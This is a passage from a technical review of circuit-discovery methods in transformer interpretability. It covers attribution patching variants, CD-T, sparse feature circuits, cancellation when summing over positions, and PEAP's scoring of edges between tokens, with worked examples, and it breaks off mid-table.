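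To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects, including those used to check each candidate. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative, such as patching random groups of nodes, and AtP\* did better still. On one factual prompt with Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the correction for queries and keys. GradDrop helped less on datasets, because different prompts produce different cancellations. For attention nodes scored over a dataset, Kramár and colleagues recommend the query and key correction without GradDrop.

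These experiments provide good evidence about estimates for single nodes, because Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of real patching. They did not test circuits or check whether high-scoring nodes matched those in circuits found by hand, and they discuss edges and circuit discovery only as extensions. As Haklay and colleagues note, Kramár and colleagues scored nodes at separate positions but did not use the scores to find positional circuits.

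### Attention heads at positions

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) built circuits from attention heads at specific tokens without using gradients. Its method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), splits a head's output vector into an irrelevant part and a relevant part. The irrelevant part is the head's mean output over a reference set of prompts, such as the IOI prompts with three unrelated names. The relevant part is the actual output minus that mean.

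CD-T carries both parts forward through the model. At each step, anything that depends only on the relevant part stays relevant, and almost everything else becomes irrelevant. An exception is the constant that a linear layer adds to its output, which CD-T divides between the two parts in proportion to their sizes. For a source head $s$ and a set of later heads $T$, the score is

$$R(s, T) = \sum_{j \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_j \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_j \rVert_1}$$

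where $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are the relevant and irrelevant parts of head $j$'s output, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A source that accounts for a large part of a later head's output gets a high score.

To find a circuit, CD-T scores every head by its contribution to the model's output and keeps the highest-scoring heads as the next targets. It then scores heads in earlier layers by their contribution to those targets, and repeats the process until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving. It can also remove heads that don't help. Researchers can treat each head as one node for the whole prompt or as a separate node at each token.

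Hsu and colleagues describe the decomposition as free of approximation, and the two parts always add up to the real activation. But the choice of how to split the activation is a convention, so the relevant part may not equal the change that patching would cause.

Taken literally, CD-T's equations can also pass a signal between positions with a weight that doesn't depend on how strongly the receiving head attends to the source position. CD-T finds the relevant part of the attention weights by applying the softmax to the relevant scores alone. If the source is a head at S2 and its signal has not yet reached END, every relevant score at END is zero, so the softmax spreads the relevant weight evenly over all the tokens.

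The method nevertheless recovered much of the IOI circuit. At END, it found the three Name Mover Heads, some of their negative and backup versions, and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. At S2, it found a Duplicate Token Head and most of the Induction Heads, but it missed one Induction Head in layer 6 and gave a high rank to a layer 5 head that is not in the hand-found circuit. At S1+1, the two Previous Token Heads scored well. Hsu and colleagues ran this analysis partly by hand and followed Wang and colleagues in choosing which positions to search, so it shows that CD-T can rank heads at a known position, which is easier than finding the position.

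The main speed and accuracy figures for CD-T come from a comparison that treated each head as one node, without separating positions. Hsu and colleagues did this because EAP could not score separate positions and ACDC would have taken too long to do so. CD-T found circuits in seconds where ACDC often took hours, and it averaged a ROC AUC of 97% over IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings. An AUC of 97% means that the method ranks a random head from the hand-found circuit above a random head from outside it 97% of the time. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on IOI and Greater-Than.

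CD-T is likely to remain practical when it splits heads by position. Scoring one source takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and the total compute grows in proportion to the number of nodes. On a 15-token prompt, each round would take about fifteen times as long as without the split.

Hsu and colleagues also tried both types of node on each task and compared how faithful the circuits were. The best IOI circuit had separate nodes for each position and contained 0.4% of them. The best circuits for Greater-Than and docstrings used whole heads and contained 5.5% and 31.3% of them, respectively. These percentages are not directly comparable, because splitting heads by position creates many more nodes. It is a little surprising that splitting the heads did not give a more faithful circuit for Greater-Than, since its prompts are perfectly aligned and positions should be easy to use.

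CD-T scores nodes and does not separate a head's direct effect on a target from its effect through other heads. Its scores also have no sign, so a head that hurts performance can rank as high as one that helps. CD-T is therefore good at finding the Negative Name Mover Heads, which ACDC missed at its usual threshold, but researchers need another test to tell whether a head helps or hurts.

### Prompts that do not line up

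Scoring positions separately brought back the need to align prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had four templates for IOI, but when they patched each layer at each token, they could use only the three in which the names fall at the same positions. They suggest that future work use semantic labels instead of token positions to include more templates. Kramár and colleagues ran many of their experiments on a single pair of prompts, mainly because this made the true effects easier to measure, so these experiments did not require alignment across prompts. Hsu and colleagues used the position labels that Wang and colleagues had created for IOI.

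*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) treats positions differently in aligned text than in unaligned text. The nodes in its circuits are features found by training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, plus an error term for the remainder. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Attention heads and neurons are usually harder to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things.

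When prompts follow a template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two token positions as two separate nodes and average each node's effect over the dataset. To test the circuit, they replace each ablated feature with its mean at that position. They use integrated gradients, taking the gradient at ten points between the clean and counterfactual activations, to estimate most nodes' effects more accurately than EAP would.

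They also estimate the effects of edges. In the simpler case, for an edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathrm{IE}}(e) = \nabla_d M \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u^* - u)$$

Here $u^* - u$ is the change in the earlier feature between the two prompts, $\nabla_u d$ is how strongly the later feature responds to the earlier one, and $\nabla_d M$ is how strongly the metric responds to the later feature. The gradient $\nabla_u d$ can pass through an attention layer, so in principle the formula covers two features at different tokens. However, Marks and colleagues train one autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. An edge found this way does not show which head carried the information or whether it travelled through a query, key or value.

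They used this method to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete", not "managers". At "athlete", some features detect that the subject is singular. At the next token, others detect the start of the relative clause. At the last token of the clause, attention brings in the information about the subject, and further features promote the singular verb. This account depends on knowing where each feature acts. It is also incomplete, because the circuit's 86 nodes recover only about 21% of the model's performance on the task.

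For text without a template, Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all the tokens of each example before averaging over examples, so each feature appears in the circuit once. One such dataset consists of short biographies, which a classifier had to label as professor or nurse. The classifier had learned to rely on gender because gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data. After Marks and colleagues removed the features they judged irrelevant to profession, accuracy on gender-balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%.

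Pooling does little harm in that application because the classifier averages the model's activations over every token of a biography, and a feature that responds to female names is unwanted at every position.

Omitting positions loses more information in the circuits that Marks and colleagues found for behaviors in ordinary text, such as continuing a numbered list. Given a text with the headings "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", the model should predict "4" after the next "Chapter". The circuit contains features that detect a "3", presumably at the "3" itself, and features that predict the next number, presumably at the final "Chapter", but it doesn't record either position. To include the positions, researchers would have to identify the matching tokens in lists of different lengths and formats.

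## What summing over positions hides

EAP sums an edge's contributions over all the tokens of a prompt, which can rank the edge too low or too high. Haklay and colleagues call these errors cancellation and overestimation, and found signs of both when they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI. A 2026 study of a copying task found less cancellation. It also found that circuits with quite different edges can do the same computation, so a change in ranking may matter less than it seems.

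### Cancellation and overestimation

Suppose an edge contributes +100, −60 and −35 at three positions, for a total of 5. An edge that contributes 10 at each position totals 30 and ranks higher, although its effect is weaker at every position. Cancellation like this lowers recall, the share of the important edges that a method finds.

Kramár and colleagues had already noted that effects can cancel between prompts, when a component helps on one and hurts on another. Haklay and colleagues observe that the same thing happens between the tokens of a single prompt.

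Summing can overestimate an edge's importance even when its scores all have the same sign. An edge that scores 15 at each of ten positions gets a total of 150, and outranks an edge that scores 100 at one position and 0 elsewhere. This lowers precision, the share of the chosen edges that are important. It can happen even when the edges' highest scores are close. In an example from Haklay and colleagues, an edge that scores 1.5 at both of two positions outranks an edge that scores 2 at one and 0 at the other.

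The ranking depends on how the contributions are combined:

| Contributions of the edge | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of the absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100, −60, −35 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| 10 at each of three positions | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 15 at each of ten positions | 150 | 150 | 15 |
| 100 at one position | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The plain sum still works for a pooled circuit, which loses little without the edge in the top row. The edge in the third row is worth including in a pooled circuit because it counts as one edge with an effect of 150. In a positional circuit, it counts as ten edges with an effect of 15 each, so the single edge with an effect of 100 is a better choice.

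### How much the rankings differ

To see how often this happens in a real model, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by three rules. With $g_{x,t}(e)$ for the EAP score of edge $e$ at position $t$ in prompt $x$, the rules are

$$A(e) = \sum_x \sum_t |g_{x,t}(e)|, \qquad B(e) = \sum_x \Bigl|\sum_t g_{x,t}(e)\Bigr|, \qquad C(e) = \sum_x \max_t |g_{x,t}(e)|$$

Comparing rule A with rule B measures cancellation. The two rules give the same result for any prompt where an edge's contributions all have the same sign, so their rankings can differ only because of opposite signs. Comparing rule A with rule C measures overestimation, because C counts only the strongest position in each prompt and an edge gains nothing from many weak contributions.

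For each pair of rules, they took the top 1%, 5% and 10% of edges from both rankings and calculated the share that the two lists did not have in common. For lists $R_1$ and $R_2$ of length $L$, this is

$$1 - \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{L}$$

Two rankings of the same edges would also differ somewhat if they came from different prompts. As a control, Haklay and colleagues applied a single rule to three subsets of the data and averaged the differences between the resulting rankings. They also calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings have the same order.

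| Comparison | Top edges | Difference | Difference in control | Rank correlation | Rank correlation in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Cancellation | 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Cancellation | 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |
| Overestimation | 1% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 0.772 | 0.984 |
| Overestimation | 5% | 14.6% | 2.1% | 0.811 | 0.993 |
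| Overestimation | 10% | 12.4% | 2.2% | 0.864 | 0.993 |

All the differences from the control are statistically significant (p < .01). The top 1% of the pooled graph contains about 325 edges. Allowing contributions to cancel replaces about 56 of them, while changing the prompts replaces about 13.

In practice, EAP differs slightly from Rule B because Syed and colleagues' code also sums over prompts before taking the absolute value. Effects can therefore cancel between prompts too, so the total cancellation in EAP may be larger than this test shows.

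The overestimation test is less direct, because rules A and C both ignore signs and neither is EAP's rule. It shows that the ranking changes considerably if only an edge's strongest position counts, but not how many of the edges that EAP keeps are unimportant. Rule C also isn't a neutral standard, since a model might need an edge at ten positions.

### What a changed ranking leaves open

A different ranking does not necessarily give a worse circuit. The IOI comparison involved no ablation, so it cannot show which list would better reproduce the model's behavior. The scores are also only EAP's rough estimates of the true effects.

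Haklay and colleagues point out that selecting the highest-scoring edges is also not enough to build a circuit, because it often leaves the embeddings and the logits poorly connected. They instead build the circuit backwards from the logits and add an edge only if it leads to a node already in the circuit, so an edge with a high score may be left out.

The model may also carry the same information along several routes. If the 56 edges that change places are substitutes for one another, both lists could produce circuits that work equally well. The ranking comparison alone can't show whether they do, though Haklay and colleagues tested the faithfulness of positional circuits separately.

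### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how much a difference between two circuits reveals about the model. They kept the task fixed, changed only how common the words in the prompts were, and checked whether the circuits changed.

Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, which followed those words the first time. The counterfactual prompt replaces the second occurrence of the five words with other random words, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

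Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands. In a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and created three datasets for each condition. They ran ACDC on each dataset for each model, which gave 75 circuits in total, all pooled over positions.

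The circuits passed the usual tests. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. In all 75 cases, removing a circuit's edges from the model reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 0.385 for two datasets from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small in every model, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for less common words also tended to have more edges. The edges alone might suggest that these models process rare and common words differently.

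However, edges specific to one band also improved accuracy on the other conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by an average of 0.733 on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from.

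It is unclear which edges this test added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those that appear in only one condition, but the reported gains match the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so the test may have added all of a band's edges outside the core. In either case, the added edges helped the other bands almost as much as the band they came from.

Different datasets from the same band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet a circuit from one dataset was about as accurate on another dataset from that band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models.

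Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. They attribute it to redundant routes in the model. ACDC can remove one route without much effect as long as another remains, and small differences in the data determine which one it keeps. In support of this, they found that edges specific to one band mostly had low scores under a separate attribution method, while edges in the universal core had high scores.

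In the largest model, however, circuits from the two less frequent bands had 92.1% accuracy on prompts from the two more frequent bands, while circuits from the more frequent bands had only 71.7% accuracy on prompts from the less frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones, which seems plausible. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The edges specific to a band again transferred well, retaining 94% to 99% of their benefit.

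They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. ACDC then found circuits with little overlap, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

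Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each circuit on the other condition's prompts before treating structural differences as evidence of different mechanisms. They also recommend keeping only the selected edges in these tests. When they kept every outgoing edge of the components in the universal core, its accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

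This warning applies to the IOI rankings too. They differ by more than sampling noise would explain, but the band circuits also differed reliably and still did the same computation. The copying experiments confirm that a ranking can be a poor guide to a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the clean and counterfactual prompts. In the four larger models, the top edges recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

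### Cancellation in the copying task

Pooling over positions also prevents the copying study from showing whether rare and common words use an edge at the same tokens. If they used it at different tokens, a transferred circuit would still include the edge at every token, so the transfer test would succeed despite the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that summing over positions can hide differences between them, and looked for such differences by computing an EAP-IG score for every edge at every position, in all 75 combinations of model, condition and dataset. The scores were exactly zero at the 17 positions before the repeated words, because the clean and counterfactual prompts are identical up to that point and patching changes nothing. These positions are probably the 16 earlier words and a start-of-text marker. The last position, where the model predicts the target,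 had 64% to 74% of the total absolute score.

They then measured how much of the total remains after summing over positions. With $g_t(e)$ for the score of edge $e$ at position $t$, the retained share is

$$\frac{\sum_e \bigl|\sum_t g_t(e)\bigr|}{\sum_e \sum_t |g_t(e)|}$$

If an edge scored +100, −60 and −35 at three positions, summing the scores would leave 5 out of a total magnitude of 195, or less than 3%. Over all edges, summing left 87% to 93% of the total magnitude, so only 7% to 13% cancelled.

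The bands also used their shared edges at nearly the same positions. The distribution of an edge's score over the five repeated words differed slightly more between circuits from different bands than between circuits from the same band. The extra difference was statistically reliable but only one or two percentage points of the score. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not regard it as evidence of different computations, because they did not run ACDC with separate decisions at each position or test how positional circuits transfer. For the same reason, the check can't rule out a difference between the bands that only a positional circuit would reveal.

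### Why the two results may differ

The results can be reconciled because they measure different things. A modest loss in total score can change the ranking substantially if a few edges bear most of the loss. For example, ten edges might each have a total absolute score of 100, and an eleventh might have 50. If one of the ten drops to 10 because its contributions cancel, and no other edge loses anything, the sum still retains 91% of the total. But the eleventh edge replaces it in the top ten, so the list changes by 10%.

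The order of the calculations may also matter. Haklay and colleagues let contributions cancel separately in each prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues seem to have combined scores over the dataset first, since they report one score per edge and position. If an edge's score at some position is positive in some prompts and negative in others, combining the prompts would already make it small, so their measure would miss some of the cancellation within individual prompts.

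The number of positions that vary is another likely reason. The IOI counterfactual changes all three names, starting with the second token of the prompt about Mary and John. Every activation from that token onwards can change, so an edge could have an effect at 13 of the 14 positions. In the copying prompts, an edge could have an effect at only five positions, and most of the score is at one of them, which limits how much can cancel. If 70% of the total absolute score is at the last position, the sum must retain at least 40% of that total, even if all the other scores have the opposite sign. It actually retained about twice that, so the other scores must often have had the same sign as those at the last position.

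IOI also seems more likely to produce opposite signs, because its metric compares two names in the prompt and the Name Mover Heads can copy either. An edge that carries names from the embeddings to the value input of one of these heads supports the right answer at "Mary" and the wrong one at "John". Patching it at "Mary" should therefore lower the logit difference, while patching it at "John" should raise it. A pooled score would add these two effects. The copying prompts have a single target and no competing answer of this kind.

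The studies also used different models and versions of EAP. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the retained share stayed between 87% and 93% across Pythia models that differ twentyfold in size, a range that includes GPT-2 small's size. The attribution method might contribute more. EAP takes the gradient at a single point, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits chosen this way gave erratic results on their larger models, while EAP-IG was more stable. Errors in the gradient could give some positions the wrong sign and make cancellation look more common than it is. Applying both measures to the same model and task, with the same attribution method, would separate these explanations.

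## Scoring edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues presented PEAP in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. PEAP drops EAP's sum over tokens, so a within-position edge gets a separate score at each token. It also adds a formula for cross-position edges, which gives what an attention head would have written at one token if one input it reads from another token had come from the counterfactual prompt. Haklay and colleagues then build a circuit from all the scores, working backwards from the model's prediction.

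### Why EAP's formula needs a shared position

EAP's formula works because a component's input is the sum of the earlier outputs at the same token. If the sender's output changes by some vector, the receiver's input changes by the same vector, and the gradient converts that into an estimated change in the metric.

A component's output is added only to the residual stream at its own token position. In IOI, a Duplicate Token Head writes its signal at S2, the second "John", and an S-Inhibition Head uses that signal at END, the last token. The Duplicate Token Head's output at S2 is not a term in the residual stream at END, so the S-Inhibition Head gets the signal through the key and value it computes at S2. A researcher could multiply the change at S2 by the gradient at END, since the two vectors have the same dimension, but the product would not estimate the effect of any patch.

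The gradient at S2 includes this route, but combines it with all the other ways the information is used at later tokens. To score the link from S2 to END separately, PEAP has to analyze the computation inside the head.

### Three patches to one head

PEAP starts from the head's attention scores $b_{ti}$, before the softmax converts them to weights:

$$b_{ti} = \frac{q_t^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(b_{t1}, \dots, b_{tt}), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

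For each head and each pair of tokens $s \le t$, Haklay and colleagues define three edges from $s$ to $t$. Each edge has its own patch. A star marks a vector from the counterfactual run.

The value edge replaces the value at $s$ and leaves the attention weights alone:

$$o_t^{\text{value}} = W_O \Bigl( \sum_{i \neq s} a_{ti}\, v_i \; + \; a_{ts}\, v_s^* \Bigr)$$

The key edge replaces the key at $s$. This changes one attention score, and through the softmax it changes all the weights:

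$$o_t^{\text{key}} = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}^{\text{key}}\, v_i, \qquad a_t^{\text{key}} = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(b_{t1}, \dots, \frac{q_t^\top k_s^*}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots, b_{tt}\Bigr)$$

The query edge also changes one attention score, but it uses the counterfactual query with the clean key:

$$o_t^{\text{query}} = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}^{\text{query}}\, v_i, \qquad a_t^{\text{query}} = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(b_{t1}, \dots, \frac{q_t^{*\top} k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots, b_{tt}\Bigr)$$

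The head computes its query at $t$, but PEAP also scores a query edge from $s$. To do this, it uses the counterfactual query only in the product with the key at $s$ and keeps the clean query for all the other keys. No ordinary run of the model would produce this mixture, but it isolates how much the query matters for reading from the token at $s$.

With $o_t^*$ for whichever of the three patched outputs applies, the score of the edge is

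$$g(e) = (o_t^* - o_t)^\top\, \nabla_{o_t} M(x)$$

The multiplication is valid here for the same reason as in EAP. The head adds its output to the residual stream at $t$, so a change in the output changes the stream at that token by the same amount.

PEAP computes $o_t^*$ exactly, including the new softmax, and uses the gradient only to approximate what happens after the head. Kramár and colleagues had already made the same correction for whole queries and keys. PEAP's key score for a pair of tokens is one term of their sum for that key.

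Each patch affects only what this head reads at $t$. If the value edge from S2 to END carries the counterfactual value, the same head still reads the clean value from S2 when it computes its output at "gave" or "drink".

For values, the scores of all the tokens that read from $s$ add up to the ordinary attribution score for patching $v_s$:

$$\sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, (v_s^* - v_s)^\top W_O^\top\, \nabla_{o_t} M \;=\; (v_s^* - v_s)^\top\, \nabla_{v_s} M$$

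The gradient already contains the total estimated effect of patching the value at S2, and PEAP divides this total among the edges from S2 to the tokens that attend to it. If the total is −0.8, for example, PEAP might assign −0.75 to the edge to END and a combined −0.05 to the other edges.

A cross-position edge joins two nodes of the same head, such as an S-Inhibition Head at S2 and that head at END. Different heads are never directly connected across positions. To reach END, the Duplicate Token Head's signal must therefore take a within-position edge into the S-Inhibition Head's value input at S2, then a cross-position edge from there to END. The S-Inhibition Head's node at S2 matters because the head computes its value there, even though its output at S2 may be of no use to the model.

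### A head with three tokens

Suppose a head at the third token has attention scores of 2, 0 and 0 for the three tokens, whose values are the single numbers 1, 0 and 0. Suppose also that $W_O$ is 1 and the metric rises by 2 for each unit increase in the head's output. The softmax gives weights of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, so the head outputs 0.787.

If the counterfactual value at the first token is 0, patching the value edge reduces the output to 0. The score is 2 × (0 − 0.787) = −1.57.

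If the counterfactual key at the first token lowers its attention score from 2 to 0, all three scores are equal and each weight becomes one third. The output falls to 0.333, so the key edge scores 2 × (0.333 − 0.787) = −0.91. A fully linear estimate would not recompute the softmax but use its slope at the clean scores, where the first weight changes by 0.787 × (1 − 0.787) = 0.168 per unit of attention score. For a drop of 2 units, this gives 2 × (−2 × 0.168) = −0.67, about a quarter too small in magnitude.

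The error can be much larger, and it can go in either direction:

| Clean attention scores | First score after the patch | Key edge, exact softmax | Key edge, fully linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.67 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −6 | −0.66 | −2.67 |

The middle row shows the error that Kramár and colleagues found when a head already gives almost all its attention to one token. In the bottom row the linear estimate is four times too big, because it is calculated as if the first weight kept falling at the same rate until it reached −1, but attention weights cannot be negative.

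Recomputing the softmax makes no difference for value edges, because the attention weights stay fixed and the output is linear in the values. A linear estimate also gives −1.57.

The key and query formulas have a simpler form, since both patches change a single attention score. The other tokens then keep the same proportions among themselves, and the head's output changes by

$$o_t^* - o_t = (a_{ts}^* - a_{ts})\; W_O\,(v_s - \bar{v}_{-s})$$

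where $a_{ts}^*$ is the new weight on token $s$ and $\bar{v}_{-s}$ is the average of the values at the other tokens, weighted by the attention they get. A key or query edge therefore scores zero if the value at $s$ equals that average, however much attention moves. A head can attend strongly to a token and still have no effect through its key, which fits the warning from Haklay and colleagues about reading circuits from attention patterns.

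The formula also shows how a query edge can matter for a token whose value is zero. Suppose the counterfactual query would give attention scores of 0, 2 and 0, so that the head would attend mainly to the second token instead of the first. The query edge from the first token scores −0.91, the same as the key edge, because it lowers the same attention score by the same amount. The query edge from the second token scores −0.64. That token contributes nothing to the output, but it takes attention away from the first token, which does contribute. The query edge from the third token scores zero.

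### What the scores leave approximate

The sum of these scores does not equal the effect of patching several edges together. In the example, the scores of the two query edges total −1.54, but replacing the whole query lowers the metric by 1.36. The scores of the key and value edges from the first token total −2.48, but patching both lowers the metric by only 1.57, because the output is then zero and there is nothing left to remove. A circuit search that adds edges one at a time by these scores can therefore misestimate the combined effect of a group of edges.

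The gradient after the head is another source of error. Like EAP, PEAP assumes the metric changes at a constant rate, but the head's output still passes through MLPs, normalisation and the attention of later layers. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper about editing what language models know, describes the usual failure, in which the gradient through a fully active neuron is close to zero even if the model's answer depends on that neuron. Circuits built from plain EAP scores can therefore miss important intermediate nodes. The paper uses EAP-IG to reduce this problem.

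*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats EAP-IG and PEAP as improvements to different parts of EAP. EAP-IG improves its estimates, while PEAP extends them to connections between tokens. Researchers could presumably combine the two by averaging the gradient in PEAP's formula over several points, though this would need more backward passes.

PEAP also keeps EAP's formula for every within-position edge, including edges into a head's query and key inputs. The gradient at those inputs passes back through the head's softmax, so the exact recomputation avoids the error of a linear approximation to the softmax only for edges between tokens, not for the edges that supply the key or query. In the example with a clean attention score of 6, suppose an earlier component lowers the score to 0 by changing the key. The cross-position key edge scores −1.32,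 while the within-position edge from that component scores about −0.06 for the same change.

This is probably a minor problem for the best-known query connection in IOI. The S-Inhibition Heads act on the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. The softmax is steepest at a weight of 0.5, so a linear estimate at 0.59 should at least not be close to zero. Heads that attend almost entirely to one token are at greater risk.

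Haklay and colleagues evaluate the scores by measuring the faithfulness of the circuits built from them. Kramár and colleagues compared node scores with the effects of real patches, but Haklay and colleagues do not do this for individual cross-position edges, so the size of these errors in practice is uncertain.

### How many edges there are

For GPT-2 small, the number of edges follows directly from the definition of the graph. At each token there are 32,491 within-position edges. Of these, 31,320 lead into the queries, keys and values of attention heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. The model has 144 heads, and each has three edges for every pair of tokens $s \le t$, which makes 432 per pair. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ such pairs, so the total is

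$$32{,}491\,T + 216\,T(T+1)$$

A Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens and 78 pairs, so by this arithmetic it has 389,892 + 33,696 = 423,588 edges. Haklay and colleagues give the average for this task as "423,59.0", clearly a misprint, perhaps for a rounded 423,590.

In 12 of the 78 pairs, a head reads from its own token. Those edges don't cross between positions, but PEAP scores them with the same formulas. The published counts probably include them, because leaving them out would give 418,404, which is further from the printed figure.

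For IOI, the formula gives the published average of about 593,000 edges at a length of about 16.4 tokens, which is plausible for these prompts. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and the same method gives about 1.59 million within-position edges per token and 3,072 edges per pair. Its average of 25.7 million edges then corresponds to about 15.9 tokens.

In short prompts, nearly all the edges are within-position ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, however, so this changes in longer text:

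| Tokens in the prompt | Within-position edges | Edges through attention | Share through attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 389,892 | 33,696 | 8% |
| 14 | 454,874 | 45,360 | 9% |
| 150 | 4,873,650 | 4,892,400 | 50% |
| 300 | 9,747,300 | 19,504,800 | 67% |
| 1,024 | 33,270,784 | 226,713,600 | 87% |

These figures are calculated for GPT-2 small with the formula above. The attention column includes a head's edges from its own token. Cross-position edges outnumber within-position edges once the input exceeds about 150 tokens. The passages that Conmy and colleagues used to study induction are about twice that length, at 300 tokens. In Llama-3-8B the crossover comes later, at a little over 1,000 tokens, because each token has many more within-position edges.

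Many edges always score zero for a given pair of prompts. In Greater-Than, the clean and counterfactual prompts are identical for the first seven tokens, so activations there don't change. Within-position edges at those tokens therefore score zero, as do value and key edges from them. Query edges from them may have nonzero scores, because a head at a later token has a different query in the counterfactual run and can apply it to an unchanged key. At most 173,975 edges, or 41% of the graph, can have a nonzero score. The graph also has a logits node at every token, although only the final one affects the metric.

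### What it costs to run

Exact patching, at one forward pass per edge, would need about 593,000 passes for an average IOI prompt. At a hundred passes per second, one prompt would take more than an hour and a half, and the 500 prompts that Haklay and colleagues used for each task would take about a month.

PEAP needs no extra passes through the model to score cross-position edges. The clean and counterfactual runs provide all the queries, keys and values, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradient at every head's output. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied PEAP to language models that grade text, and describes the computation as one forward and backward sweep for each pair of prompts. The metric was the model's expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives to each. PEAP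 works with any differentiable metric.

The remaining step is to compute the patched head outputs. With the shorter formula for key and query patches, the time this takes grows with the square of the prompt's length, as it does with the correction by Kramár and colleagues.

Storage also becomes an issue for long prompts. At four bytes per score, the scores for a typical IOI prompt take up a couple of megabytes. For GPT-2 small on 1,024 tokens they would take up about a gigabyte, and for Llama-3-8B about 13 gigabytes. A program can avoid storing every prompt's scores separately by adding them to a running total, if the prompts line up or share a schema.

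Haklay and colleagues do not give running times, but one remark suggests that scoring edges took a noticeable amount of time. When they needed a quick way to find the important tokens in each prompt, they considered adding up edge scores but rejected this as "computationally expensive". They proposed scoring nodes instead, which takes much less time, and eventually chose a still simpler method based on the gradient at each token's embedding.

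### Building a circuit backwards from the output

Instead of keeping the $k$ highest-scoring edges, as EAP does, Haklay and colleagues use a slightly modified version of an algorithm that Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov published in 2024:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits node at the final token.
2. Look at every edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, and add the one whose score has the largest absolute value. If the node at its other end is new, add that too.
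3. Repeat this for $N$ steps, where $N$ is the desired number of edges.
4. Remove every node that no path in the circuit connects to an embedding, along with its edges.

The algorithm is greedy: it takes the best available edge at each step and never changes an earlier choice. The first three steps ensure that every node in the circuit has a route to the prediction, and the last ensures that each also has a route from the input.

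A small example with invented scores shows the difference from simple sorting. Suppose these are the only edges in an IOI prompt with scores above zero in size:

| Edge | Where | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover Head to logits | END | 3.0 |
| S-Inhibition Head to Name Mover Head's query | END | 1.2 |
| S-Inhibition Head's value edge | S2 to END | 1.0 |
| One MLP to a later MLP | "store" | 0.9 |
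| Duplicate Token Head to S-Inhibition Head's value | S2 | 0.8 |
| Last MLP to logits | END | 0.7 |
| Duplicate Token Head's key edge | S1 to S2 | 0.6 |
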